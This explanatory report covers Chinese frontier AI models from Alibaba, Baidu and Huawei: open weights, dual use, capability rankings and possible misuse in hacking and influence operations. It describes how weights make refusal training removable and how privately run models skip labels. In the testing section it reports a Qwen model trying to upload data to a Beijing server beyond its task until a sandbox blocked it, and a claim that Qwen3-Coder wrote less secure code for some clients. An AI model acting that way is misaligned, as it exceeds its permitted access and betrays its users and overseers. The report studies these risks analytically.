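# Chinese frontier AI models and their potential use in cyber and influence operations

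## Background: the developers, open weights and dual use

Chinese frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems that companies in China build. They include large language models, which write text and computer code, and models that produce images, speech and video. Many can also work as agents, which means that software connects them to tools such as a web browser or a command line so they can carry out multi-step tasks. Governments and security researchers study these models because the same abilities could help someone break into computer networks or run an influence operation, which is a coordinated effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Many Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and outsiders mostly can't see what people do with them on their own machines.

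### The developers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models openly, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025). Nine companies are most relevant to this report.

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and has published hundreds of them.
- Baidu, the search company, makes the Ernie models. Its chief executive long argued for closed models, but in June 2025 the company published Ernie 4.5.
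- Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips, develops the Pangu models and has published some of them.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists its Hy3, with 299 billion parameters, among the open releases of July 2026.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot as a hosted service and publishes the weights of other models.
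- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, which it published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and publishes the weights of its flagships, lately some days after launch.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It published GLM-5.3 in September 2026 under a licence of its own, as Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* records.
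- MiniMax, a Shanghai company, favoured closed models until 2025 and has since published many.

Much of this openness is recent. Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing open models, reported that Baidu had no releases on the site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each multiplied theirs by eight or nine. This openness is also reversible. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that it would publish its new flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Three months later it withheld the weights of its next flagship, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

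### What open release gives away

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Small models have under a billion of them and the largest have trillions. Together they determine what the model produces for any input, so having the weights amounts to having the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while developers of closed-weight models keep them private and process customers' requests on their own servers. Strictly, "open source" also requires releasing the code and data behind the training. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that most models people call open are only open-weight.

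Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on private machines, where the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. The largest models need a rack of expensive servers, but models with fewer than ten billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads tracked in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), and many of these fit on a good personal computer. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card reach the level of the best systems of the day within a year.

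Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. Most people do this for ordinary reasons, such as improving its legal Danish or teaching it a house style for customer emails. But a model refuses dangerous requests only because it was trained to, and that behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned. Further training can remove it, and the altered copy can then be uploaded for others to use. The original developer can't recall any of these copies. The developer's licence may forbid certain uses, but that does little to stop someone who is already breaking the law in secret.

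A closed provider keeps more control because it can log and filter requests, ban accounts, and change or withdraw the model overnight. Moonshot used this kind of control for commercial reasons in July 2026, while it still held the only copy of Kimi K3. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within the week, after which other companies could host K3 for anyone they liked.

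Protections therefore fall into two layers. Model-level safeguards, chiefly training to refuse harmful requests, are part of the model itself, so anyone who obtains the weights can remove them. System-level safeguards (input and output filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans) run on the developer's servers and are not included with the weights. Many users of open models, however, download nothing and rent access from a hosting company instead. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), a report from a marketplace through which developers call many firms' models, counts 131 such hosts. Each can choose whether to add its own filters and monitoring, so an open-weight model may still be supervised, but supervision is optional. Whether the benefits of open release justify that is disputed.

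### Dual use, and what an operation needs besides a model

An ability is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that reads code can find a memory error, which the program's maintainers can repair or an intruder can exploit. A model that writes fluent text can answer a shop's customers in five languages or write posts for a persona, an invented online identity run as if it were a real person. Image generation can illustrate a history lesson or produce a fake account's profile photograph. Voice cloning lets a patient who can no longer speak sound like herself again, but it could also be used to fake a politician's statement. Video models can match a lecturer's lips to a translated soundtrack, which is most of what forging a speech requires. In each case, both uses depend on the same ability, so a developer cannot prevent only the harmful one by removing a technical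 feature.

Cyber and influence operations require more than a capable model. An intruder also needs a way to reach the target's machines, servers that can't be traced back to him, enough skill to notice when the model is wrong, and some idea of which computers hold anything worth taking. A propagandist needs accounts that platform moderators don't remove, and an audience, which is usually harder to get because plenty of fluent text goes unread.

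Models make some of these ingredients cheaper. An agent can supply part of the skill and do most of the work that requires patience. On OpenRouter, the average price of a million paid tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) fell from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the marketplace's annual report. The fall reflects lower list prices, a shift towards cheaper models and heavier reuse of stored input. As a result, the repetitive work involved in both network scanning and running fake accounts costs far less than it did a year ago. Cheaper tokens do not provide access to a ministry's network or real followers.

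### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about misuse rest on test results, documented use or measured effect, and public debate often lets one stand in for another.

Evaluators test a model by giving it a task under controlled conditions. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet delivered to users, into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. The result proves that the model can do the job with that team's tools, instructions and budget, but not that any criminal has done it. A test can understate a model's ability if the evaluator puts little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance. It can also overstate how well the model would do in a real attack if nobody was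 defending the practice network.

Evidence that a particular group used a particular model, or meant to, comes from incident reports, seized or leaked files, procurement notices and the announcements of companies that ban abusive customers. These sources vary in strength. A procurement notice proves only that an office wanted to buy something, and a sales brochure proves only what the seller promised. Closed providers can see their own customers' misuse and sometimes publish it, but developers can't see how people use privately hosted copies of their models, so a short list of known abuses of Chinese open models is weak evidence that abuse is rare.

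Measured effects, such as data stolen, hours of outage, people reached or opinions changed, are the hardest to establish because they require an estimate of what would have happened anyway. A hacker who consulted a chatbot might have got in without it, and a forged video with a million views may have changed no votes.

Policy papers can easily blur the difference between these kinds of evidence. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, states in its opening pages that Chinese AI systems "are powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure". The accompanying note cites laboratory test results for DeepSeek's models and two senators' press release about "Chinese AI-enabled hackers", a phrase that does not specify whose AI the hackers used. The claim may be right, but the titles of these two sources do not establish it.

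### How widely people use the models, and how good they are

Nobody can count every copy of an open model, so all adoption figures are proxies. Lambert and Brand provide the most careful download count, tracking about 1,500 leading language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones there in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, up from 97 million a year earlier, while American models had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives of open models were built on Chinese models.

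Download counts do not measure how many people use a model. Automated software tests inflate them by repeatedly downloading the same small model, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. The counts also depend on how downloads are defined. In August 2026, Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) put Qwen's downloads at 3 billion, and Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, wrote that this figure covered only six months. That would average about 500 million a month, whereas Lambert and Brand counted 154 million for Qwen in February. Growth could explain part of the difference, but the two counts probably do not cover the same files, so they cannot reliably be combined into one trend.

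According to figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models handled at least 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026. Seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models on the platform are Chinese, and 凤凰网 puts their share of open-weight traffic at 83%. However, OpenRouter reports that closed models still account for nearly three quarters of customer spending on the platform. OpenRouter also attracts developers who shop around on price, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

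Most of the models that handle the bulk of this traffic are not the strongest ones. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a light and cheap model, processed 41 trillion tokens in one October week, more than three times as many as the runner-up. Estimates of how far China trails the frontier, however, concern its flagship models.

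*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open models trail publicly available closed ones. It counts the days since a closed model first reached the open model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

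Estimates of the gap vary with the measure used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that on a different index from the same testing firm, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5.1 on launch day and behind only one model. In May 2026, Epoch AI used its own index to put the average lag of the best open models at four months. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers tune their models to well-known tests, so three months is probably nearer the lower end of the true gap than the middle. Epoch AI's October estimate put the lag in hacking skills at about six to seven months, longer than Raschka's figure.

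How reassuring a lag is depends on what the leading models could already do when it began. CNAS makes a strong case for judging Chinese systems by what they can do in absolute terms. If a certain level of skill is enough to break into a poorly defended hospital's systems, the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't protect the hospital. The lag only gives it a few months to repair its systems before a model with that skill can be downloaded.

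### Duties to the state

Chinese law obliges companies to help the authorities. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and the security services. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them.

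Since August 2023, separate content rules have required providers of generative AI services to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out material that incites subversion or damages national unity. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The rules do not cover models offered only abroad, but firms often train one model for use at home and abroad, so some of the training done to comply with the rules may remain in the weights that foreigners download.

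Analysts and Chinese companies disagree about how far the duty to cooperate reaches in practice. CNAS takes the strong view that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector", and that the state can therefore use a private developer whenever it wishes. Huawei has rejected this view for years. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that the company would refuse an order to build a back door into its equipment even if the law required one. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a field of many actors with their own commercial motives, in which government support for open models has been substantial but is not the only cause of their success. But a firm's commercial motives do not determine how it would respond to an order, and China has no independent court in which the firm could reliably contest one. Because the secrecy clause makes outsiders unlikely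 to hear of such an order, the lack of public cases is consistent with either view.

The risk to users depends partly on how they run the model. Chinese authorities could demand the text that a person types into a chatbot hosted in China. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a disconnected computer sends the developer nothing, so the remaining concern is how training shaped the model's behavior. If a Chinese model with public weights appears in a military tender or a hacker's toolkit, its name alone is not evidence that the developer helped, because the buyer or hacker needed no help to obtain it.

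## Alibaba's text, image, speech and video models

Alibaba builds models that generate text, code, images, speech and video. An influence operation could therefore get most of the kinds of material it needs from one company, and the coding models are also relevant to hacking. Alibaba publishes the weights of some models and keeps others on its own servers.

| Model | Output | Release | Parameters | Access |
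|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | Text and code | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Alibaba's servers only |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Text and code | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Public weights |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Text and code | August 2026 | 27 billion | Public weights |
| Qwen-Image | Images | August 2025 | 20 billion | Public weights |
| Qwen3-TTS | Speech | January 2026 | Up to 1.7 billion | Public weights |
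| HappyHorse 1.0 | Video with sound | April 2026 | 15 billion | Hosted service |
| HappyWan | Video with sound | December 2026 | Not known | Hosted service |

### How the language models work

A language model produces text one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary (about 248,000 in Qwen3.8-Max), picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, the developer feeds the model real text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*.

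A second phase of training teaches the model to complete tasks. For Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba set practice tasks of up to several days' work. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an automatic grader ran the resulting code and checked texts and images against written criteria. When the finished model works as an agent, it writes a command as ordinary text, a surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model predicts what should come next. This process is the same whether the command repairs a server or breaks into one, so developers have to train the model separately to refuse harmful requests.

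Both Max models are mixtures of experts, which run only part of the network for each token. According to Qwen's model card for the published weights, a selector in each layer of Qwen3.8-Max picks 10 of 512 sub-networks, and one more always runs. The model therefore uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion. This reduces the computation needed for each answer, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes a compressed copy that runs on eight Nvidia Blackwell chips. A government or a cloud company can easily afford that. A small criminal group would more likely rent access or use Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a laptop.

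### How good they are

Independent testers ranked the August models close to the frontier. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 at launch on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. It ranked fifth among all models and second among open-weight ones, two points behind Moonshot's Kimi K3. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, and its score may matter more for misuse because far more people can run it.

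The evidence on Qwen4-Max comes mostly from Alibaba. The company told the press that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, as Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported. But the model came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's launch announcement, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Stan highlighted two results. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 against 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, it scored 48.5 against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. An intruder's agent would spend most of its time at a command line, so the Terminal-Bench result is probably the better guide to hacking skill.

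### Open in August, closed in November

Qwen4-Max looks like a retreat from openness only when compared with Qwen3.8-Max, the one Max model Alibaba has published so far. Alibaba began the Max line in January 2025 and for a year and a half sold access to it while publishing only smaller models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* records that Qwen3.7-Max was closed too. The published version of Qwen3.8-Max is more limited than the one Alibaba hosts. It reads only text, while the hosted version also takes images and video. By default, it handles 262,144 tokens at once, which users can extend, while the hosted version handles a million.

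Alibaba has almost no control over misuse of Qwen3.8-Max. The licence terms are mainly commercial, requiring attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and a separate agreement from large companies that resell the model. Qwen3.8-27B has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has even fewer requirements. On 31 October 2026, less than three months after Qwen3.8-27B was released, Interpretic AI published a version of it without the political censorship, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Interpretic removed refusals on political questions, which does not prove that refusals on hacking can be removed as easily.

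Alibaba keeps a closed provider's controls over Qwen4-Max, though outsiders cannot see how well it uses them. It may not keep those controls over the whole Qwen4 family, because it has promised to publish smaller models. On 17 November, PyTorchKR found no Qwen4 weights on Hugging Face and no announced release date or model size.

### Images and video

Qwen-Image, like most image generators, works by removing noise. During training, the developer mixes a captioned picture *x* with random noise *n* to get (1 − *t*)*x* + *tn*, where *t* ranges from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise), and trains the model to predict the difference *n* − *x*. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and a written request. At each step, the model estimates the direction towards a picture that fits the request, and the program moves slightly that way. This takes some tens of steps, all on a compressed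 version of the image, which a separate network then expands into pixels. In the abstract of the technical report, hosted on Hugging Face, the developers claim significant advances in writing legible text inside pictures and in editing images precisely. These capabilities are useful for making posters and packaging, and also for forging screenshots or letterheads.

Video generators such as Alibaba's published Wan models apply the same procedure to many frames at once. Processing the frames together keeps a face the same from one moment to the next, but it also makes long clips require much more computation. In the usual design, the model compares each patch of each frame with every other patch, so doubling the length of a clip roughly quadruples the computation needed for these comparisons.

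HappyHorse 1.0 appeared anonymously on Artificial Analysis's video ranking and reached first place before Alibaba confirmed that the model was its own (Dao Insights, *HappyHorse 1.0*). Voters in that ranking compare clips without knowing which model made them. The model led the rankings for video made from text and from a still image, according to van Weelie (2026), in *Alibaba Launches HappyHorse-1.0*, and it generates sound and picture in a single pass. The blind vote is good evidence that people liked the clips, but it does not measure whether viewers would mistake them for real footage of a person they know.

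Alibaba released HappyWan, the successor to both HappyHorse and Wan, on 8 December 2026. It generates up to 45 seconds of video at a time, which Alibaba calls the longest in the world, and accepts up to 70 reference files: 50 images, 10 videos and 10 sound recordings. Users can request a change at a particular second without altering the rest. According to 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴推出AI视频生成模型HappyWan* (2026), which reprints Alibaba's description, characters can speak dozens of languages and dialects, and their skin keeps its texture instead of having the smoothed "AI face" of older models. These are Alibaba's own claims. The technology site 爱范儿 tested the model on a dance video, a science-fiction trailer and a short drama for *实测阿里 HappyWan，我终于体会到了 AI 拍大片的快乐* (2026), but a reviewer's trial does not replace a blind ranking, and the model has had little time to receive one.

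Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. At HappyWan's lowest price of 0.3 yuan a second, a full 45-second clip costs 13.5 yuan, or about $2. Failed attempts add to the cost, and longer videos require joining clips, so faces, clothes and rooms can change from one clip to the next. Alibaba advertised better consistency in June with HappyHorse 1.1, as 华尔街见闻's *阿里巴巴发布视频生成模型HappyHorse 1.1* reported, and again in December, which suggests that earlier versions had not solved the problem.

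Alibaba can monitor the use of its best video model, HappyWan. 第一财经's launch notice, *阿里巴巴新一代视频生成大模型HappyWan正式发布* (2026), lists access through Alibaba's own website and apps and a few other hosted platforms. Someone who wants to make video unobserved can use the older Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 models, whose weights Alibaba published in 2025. The smaller versions run on a single consumer graphics card, but they make clips of only about five seconds.

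### Speech

Speech models like Qwen3-TTS use the same method as language models. One network compresses recorded sound into a sequence of codes, similar to the tokens in text. The main model takes a sentence and the codes from a short recording of a person, then predicts the codes for that person reading the sentence aloud. Another network turns the predicted codes back into sound. Because the recording contains the person's pitch, accent and rhythm, the model can continue in the same voice without further training.

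Qwen3-TTS needs a three-second sample to clone a voice, according to Alibaba's technical report, so most voicemail greetings would be long enough. The model supports ten languages, and its weights are public. A hosted predecessor, Qwen3-TTS-Flash, supported ten languages and several Chinese dialects in 2025, and Alibaba claimed that it outperformed products from ElevenLabs and OpenAI, according to McGuinness in *Qwen Goes to the Max*. A three-second sample contains little information about how someone sounds when angry or tired, so a relative may notice errors in a cloned voice that a stranger would miss.

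Alibaba's speech models combine public weights, modest hardware requirements and convincing output more fully than its other generative models. Qwen3-TTS has under two billion parameters and can run on a user's own ordinary graphics card, so only the user knows whose voice it copied.

### From abilities to operations

An operation usually begins with someone reading through stolen emails or a year of collected posts. A language model can translate, summarise and rank such material at very low cost. This is the best-documented way Alibaba's models could serve state work, because Chinese military buyers have acquired them, though the purchases alone do not show how the buyers used them.

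The other potential uses are inferences from what the models can do. Qwen can draft posts and translate them into the idiom of a target country. Qwen4-Max costs $4.50 per million output tokens, enough for roughly 14,000 short posts if the model spends no tokens on reasoning. Qwen-Image can give each persona a face that a reverse image search won't find elsewhere. Operators could use a cloned voice for a fake phone call or a "leaked" recording, and HappyWan could generate footage of an event that never happened, with the same invented witness in several shots. The coding models could help an intruder understand unfamiliar software or write a believable email to an employee.

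No public report appears to tie Qwen-Image, Qwen3-TTS or HappyWan to a named operation. CNAS counts Alibaba among seven Chinese developers whose systems raise the risk of influence campaigns and espionage. It bases its general framework on the models' abilities and the state's legal powers. It also reports that in March 2026 millions of people in China connected OpenClaw, a program for running agents, to models such as Qwen in order to automate everyday tasks.

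### What Alibaba discloses about safety

Alibaba has published the weights of its flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, so it cannot recall the model. The model card reports results on 31 benchmarks of coding, office work, knowledge and reasoning. None of them measures whether the model refuses harmful requests or how far it could get in carrying out an attack.

Alibaba disclosed more about Qwen4-Max. By its own account, it removed training data that would have improved the model's attack skills, kept data on finding and fixing flaws, and trained the model not to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also told Reuters that internal evaluations found no evidence that the model would significantly expand a user's ability to do dangerous things, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). The only number it gave was a score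 of 14.7% on a test of secure code generation, up from 8% for the previous model. That test measures whether the model writes secure code, which has little to do with whether it would help someone attack other people's programs.

Removing data is a more durable safeguard than training refusals, because a model that never learned a technique cannot reveal it when someone strips the refusals out. An attacker would have to teach it the skill from scratch. But data that teaches attack is hard to separate from data that teaches defence, since people have to understand a flaw before they can fix it. The measure would also be most useful in a model with public weights, but Alibaba announced it for one that it already controls. The promised smaller Qwen4 models would benefit if Alibaba built them from the same filtered data.

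Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for their models. The consultancy SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026 and found public safety results for 31. Only nine of those 31 had results published by the day the model became available. The companies may have run tests that they did not publish. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a separate model that hosts can use to screen requests and answers.

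### What outsiders have tested

No government institute or independent laboratory appears to have published a test of a current Qwen model for cyber misuse. Such a test would measure how often the model agrees to help with an attack and how far it gets in attacking a simulated network, called a cyber range. By CNAS's count, the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026.

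The closest thing to a measurement of cyber capability in Alibaba's models is a benchmark result for XekRung-27B, which Alibaba built for security work. In September 2026 it ranked first on the CyberGym benchmark, with a success rate of 88.9%, according to 新浪网's *中国模型首登CyberGym榜首！阿里自研AI安全模型实现“小强”突破* (2026). In CyberGym, an agent receives a description of a known flaw in real software and must produce an input that triggers it, which is the first step towards an exploit. The result shows that Alibaba can fit a great deal of this skill into a fairly small model. It is little evidence of what the general Qwen models can do, and no evidence of whether they would refuse such requests.

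A finding from Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells competing models, drew more attention. Cohere was running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from August, on a benchmark that asks an agent to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, but the sandbox blocked it. This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and repeating the prompt produced a normal answer, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026). Cohere calculated that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could still see up to 100 such calls.

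Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) noted that outside researchers thought a leftover habit from training was a more likely cause than espionage. The behaviour was rare and the file worthless, which fits that explanation, since a model that had practised on many machines in Alibaba's own cloud might well repeat a routine upload in the wrong place. Either way, the case concerns a danger to the model's users and isn't evidence of what an attacker could do with Qwen.

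In October, the security company Hirundo reported that in its tests, Qwen3-Coder wrote safer code for some clients than for others, depending on whose name appeared in the developer's instructions. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of the model. The anoni.net community had found no independent replication of the result by 1 November.

### Labels and watermarks

Developers can mark synthetic media in three ways. A visible label, such as a line of text in the corner of a video, informs viewers directly, but anyone can crop it out. Metadata can name the service that made the file, but it often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or a platform re-encodes the upload. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that only software can detect. It survives more handling than metadata, but heavy compression or deliberate editing can destroy it.

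Since 1 September 2025, Chinese law has required services in China to put visible or audible labels on generated media that could mislead the public, and to record in the file's metadata that it is synthetic and who produced it. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. A provider may leave off the visible label when a user asks, if the user accepts responsibility and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Social platforms must look for the marks and warn viewers. HappyWan's launch notice in 第一财经 covers length, reference files, languages and editing, but not how clips are labelled.

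These duties fall on services and in practice don't reach downloaded weights. A program usually adds the label or watermark after the model has finished, so someone who runs Qwen-Image, Qwen3-TTS or an older Wan model privately can skip that step. A mark can help an investigator trace a clip to a hosted service, but the investigator can learn almost nothing from its absence, because real recordings don't carry one either.

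## Baidu's Ernie and Huawei's Pangu models

Baidu and Huawei are among China's largest technology companies, but much less is known about how people could misuse Ernie and Pangu than about how they could misuse DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. Baidu also hosts tools for making video and speech, and Huawei makes the Ascend chips that other Chinese developers use to train and run their models.

### Baidu's current models

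Baidu's most versatile model, its latest hosted flagship and its newest downloadable model are all different systems.

| Model | Released | Output | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 (ten models) | June 2025 | Text | Up to 424 billion | Public weights |
| ERNIE 5.0 | January 2026 | Text, images, audio, video | About 2.4 trillion | Baidu's servers only |
| ERNIE 5.1 | May 2026 | Text | About a third of ERNIE 5.0's | Baidu's servers only |
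| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | November 2026 | Text | 280 billion | Public weights |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | November 2026 | Text | 280 billion | Public weights |

ERNIE 5.0 accepts and produces text, images, video and audio. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one network does this. The model turns every medium into tokens and predicts them in groups, whereas Alibaba's image model starts from noise. For a picture, ERNIE 5.0 predicts a small, coarse version first and then larger, finer ones. It does the same for video, working forward frame by frame. For speech, it predicts sound codes, as Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS does. One hosted model could therefore write a false news story, illustrate it and read it aloud, though Baidu would have a record of the requests.

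Baidu trained ERNIE 5.0 so that parts of it would also work alone. In a quarter of the training steps, it skipped some of the network's layers, and in a fifth it left out some of the specialist sub-networks. A version with 36% of the parameters performed almost as well as the full model. Baidu then extracted ERNIE 5.1 from the larger model and said this took 6% of the usual pre-training cost, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*.

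Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base as they stood at the end of pre-training, before the phase in which developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, so there are no trained refusals to remove. Baidu wrote in *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) that it wanted to give researchers a clean starting point, and that it had chosen training data rich in whole code repositories because the ability to work with them is hard to add later. But a base model mostly continues whatever text it receives, so turning it into a reliable agent takes expertise and more training. It also takes substantial hardware, since at one byte per parameter the weights fill about 280 gigabytes, roughly ten times the memory of a good consumer graphics card.

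ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview needs less work to adapt. Baidu trained it further for coding and agent tasks and published the weights on 24 November under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). The model can process up to a million tokens at once, enough for a large program's source code or a sizeable archive of stolen email.

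### How Ernie ranks

ERNIE 5.0 was briefly the top-rated Chinese model on LMArena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In January 2026, it scored 1,460 and ranked eighth overall, The Decoder reported. A preview of ERNIE 5.1 scored 1,476 in May but ranked 13th because competitors had also improved. The finished ERNIE 5.1 ranked fourth on the site's web search leaderboard.

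Baidu's management said in August that Ernie would return to the industry's top tier, which implies that it had fallen out (TechNode, *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier*, 2026). Older rankings don't establish where Ernie stands now, because Baidu trained the 5.5 model from scratch. Baidu claims that this model scores competitively on Terminal-Bench, the command-line test on which Alibaba's Qwen4-Max did poorly. Even a current LMArena score would be weak evidence of hacking ability, because voters there choose the answers they like.

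### Video, speech and image tools

Baidu's most relevant product for influence operations is a hosted video model for expressive human faces, launched on 12 November 2026. It takes a script of up to 4,000 characters and produces a video of a person speaking it with matching expressions and gestures. *百度发布两款应用模型，李彦宏：会持续研发基础大模型* (赵, 2026) reported that the model voices the whole script in one pass, which keeps the speaker's tone and rhythm consistent. Generating speech line by line often produces audible jumps. Baidu says the fastest version generates a minute of video in a minute. That is fast enough in principle for a live video call, but a convincing call also requires replies with almost no delay, and Baidu gave no figure for the delay.

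Baidu also sells Yijing, a tool for making "digital humans", and used it to produce a clip in which an artificial presenter interviews the company's founder, Robin Li. According to *百度世界2026* (2026), an account of the launch by the Chinese business site 财经网, a new feature adapts a successful short drama's plot, characters and settings to another country in one step, for 0.2 yuan per second of video, or 12 yuan (under $2) per minute. Baidu built the feature for studios that sell dramas abroad. A propagandist could use it to tell one story in a dozen countries with local-looking actors, though no public case appears to involve it.

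These video tools run on Baidu's servers. For private use, Baidu has published the ERNIE-Image family of image models and models that read pictures and scanned documents, according to its *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* page on Hugging Face. An intelligence service could use the document readers to search photographed paperwork, and an insurance company could use them for the same task.

### The monitoring dataset on a Baidu server

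The best-known evidence of political use connected with Baidu involves its servers, but possibly none of its models. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that a security researcher known as NetAskari had found an unprotected database on a Baidu server. It held about 133,000 pieces of Chinese text, some as recent as December 2024, along with instructions for a language model to pick out sensitive ones. The texts included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, and mentioned Taiwan thousands of times.

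The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined the material and found that the instructions directed a model to sort text into 38 categories for public opinion monitoring. In China, this means tracking what people say online so that officials, or sometimes companies, can respond before a complaint spreads. Keyword filters have long done part of this work, but they miss irony and allusion. A language model can recognise, without a list of banned words, that a post about an old proverb is really about a politician.

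The files therefore show that somebody had used a language model for political sorting, but they do not identify that person or organisation. Baidu rents server space to many customers, and TechCrunch cautioned that the location of the data did not indicate Baidu's involvement. Nor does the location establish that the model was Ernie, since a customer can run any model on a rented server. The Pentagon's listing of Baidu as a Chinese military company does not establish either point. The dataset also does not record the system's effects, such as how many posts it flagged in practice or what happened to the people who wrote them.

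### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei has aimed Pangu at industry and government more than at the public. The best-known scientific result from Pangu is Pangu-Weather, a forecasting model that Huawei researchers described in Nature in 2023. Other versions serve mines, banks and factories, and one generates driving footage for training self-driving cars.

Huawei began publishing Pangu language models at the end of June 2025. The first two had 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and a 718-billion-parameter model followed later that year under the name openPangu. Huawei's licence for the early releases barred their use in the European Union.

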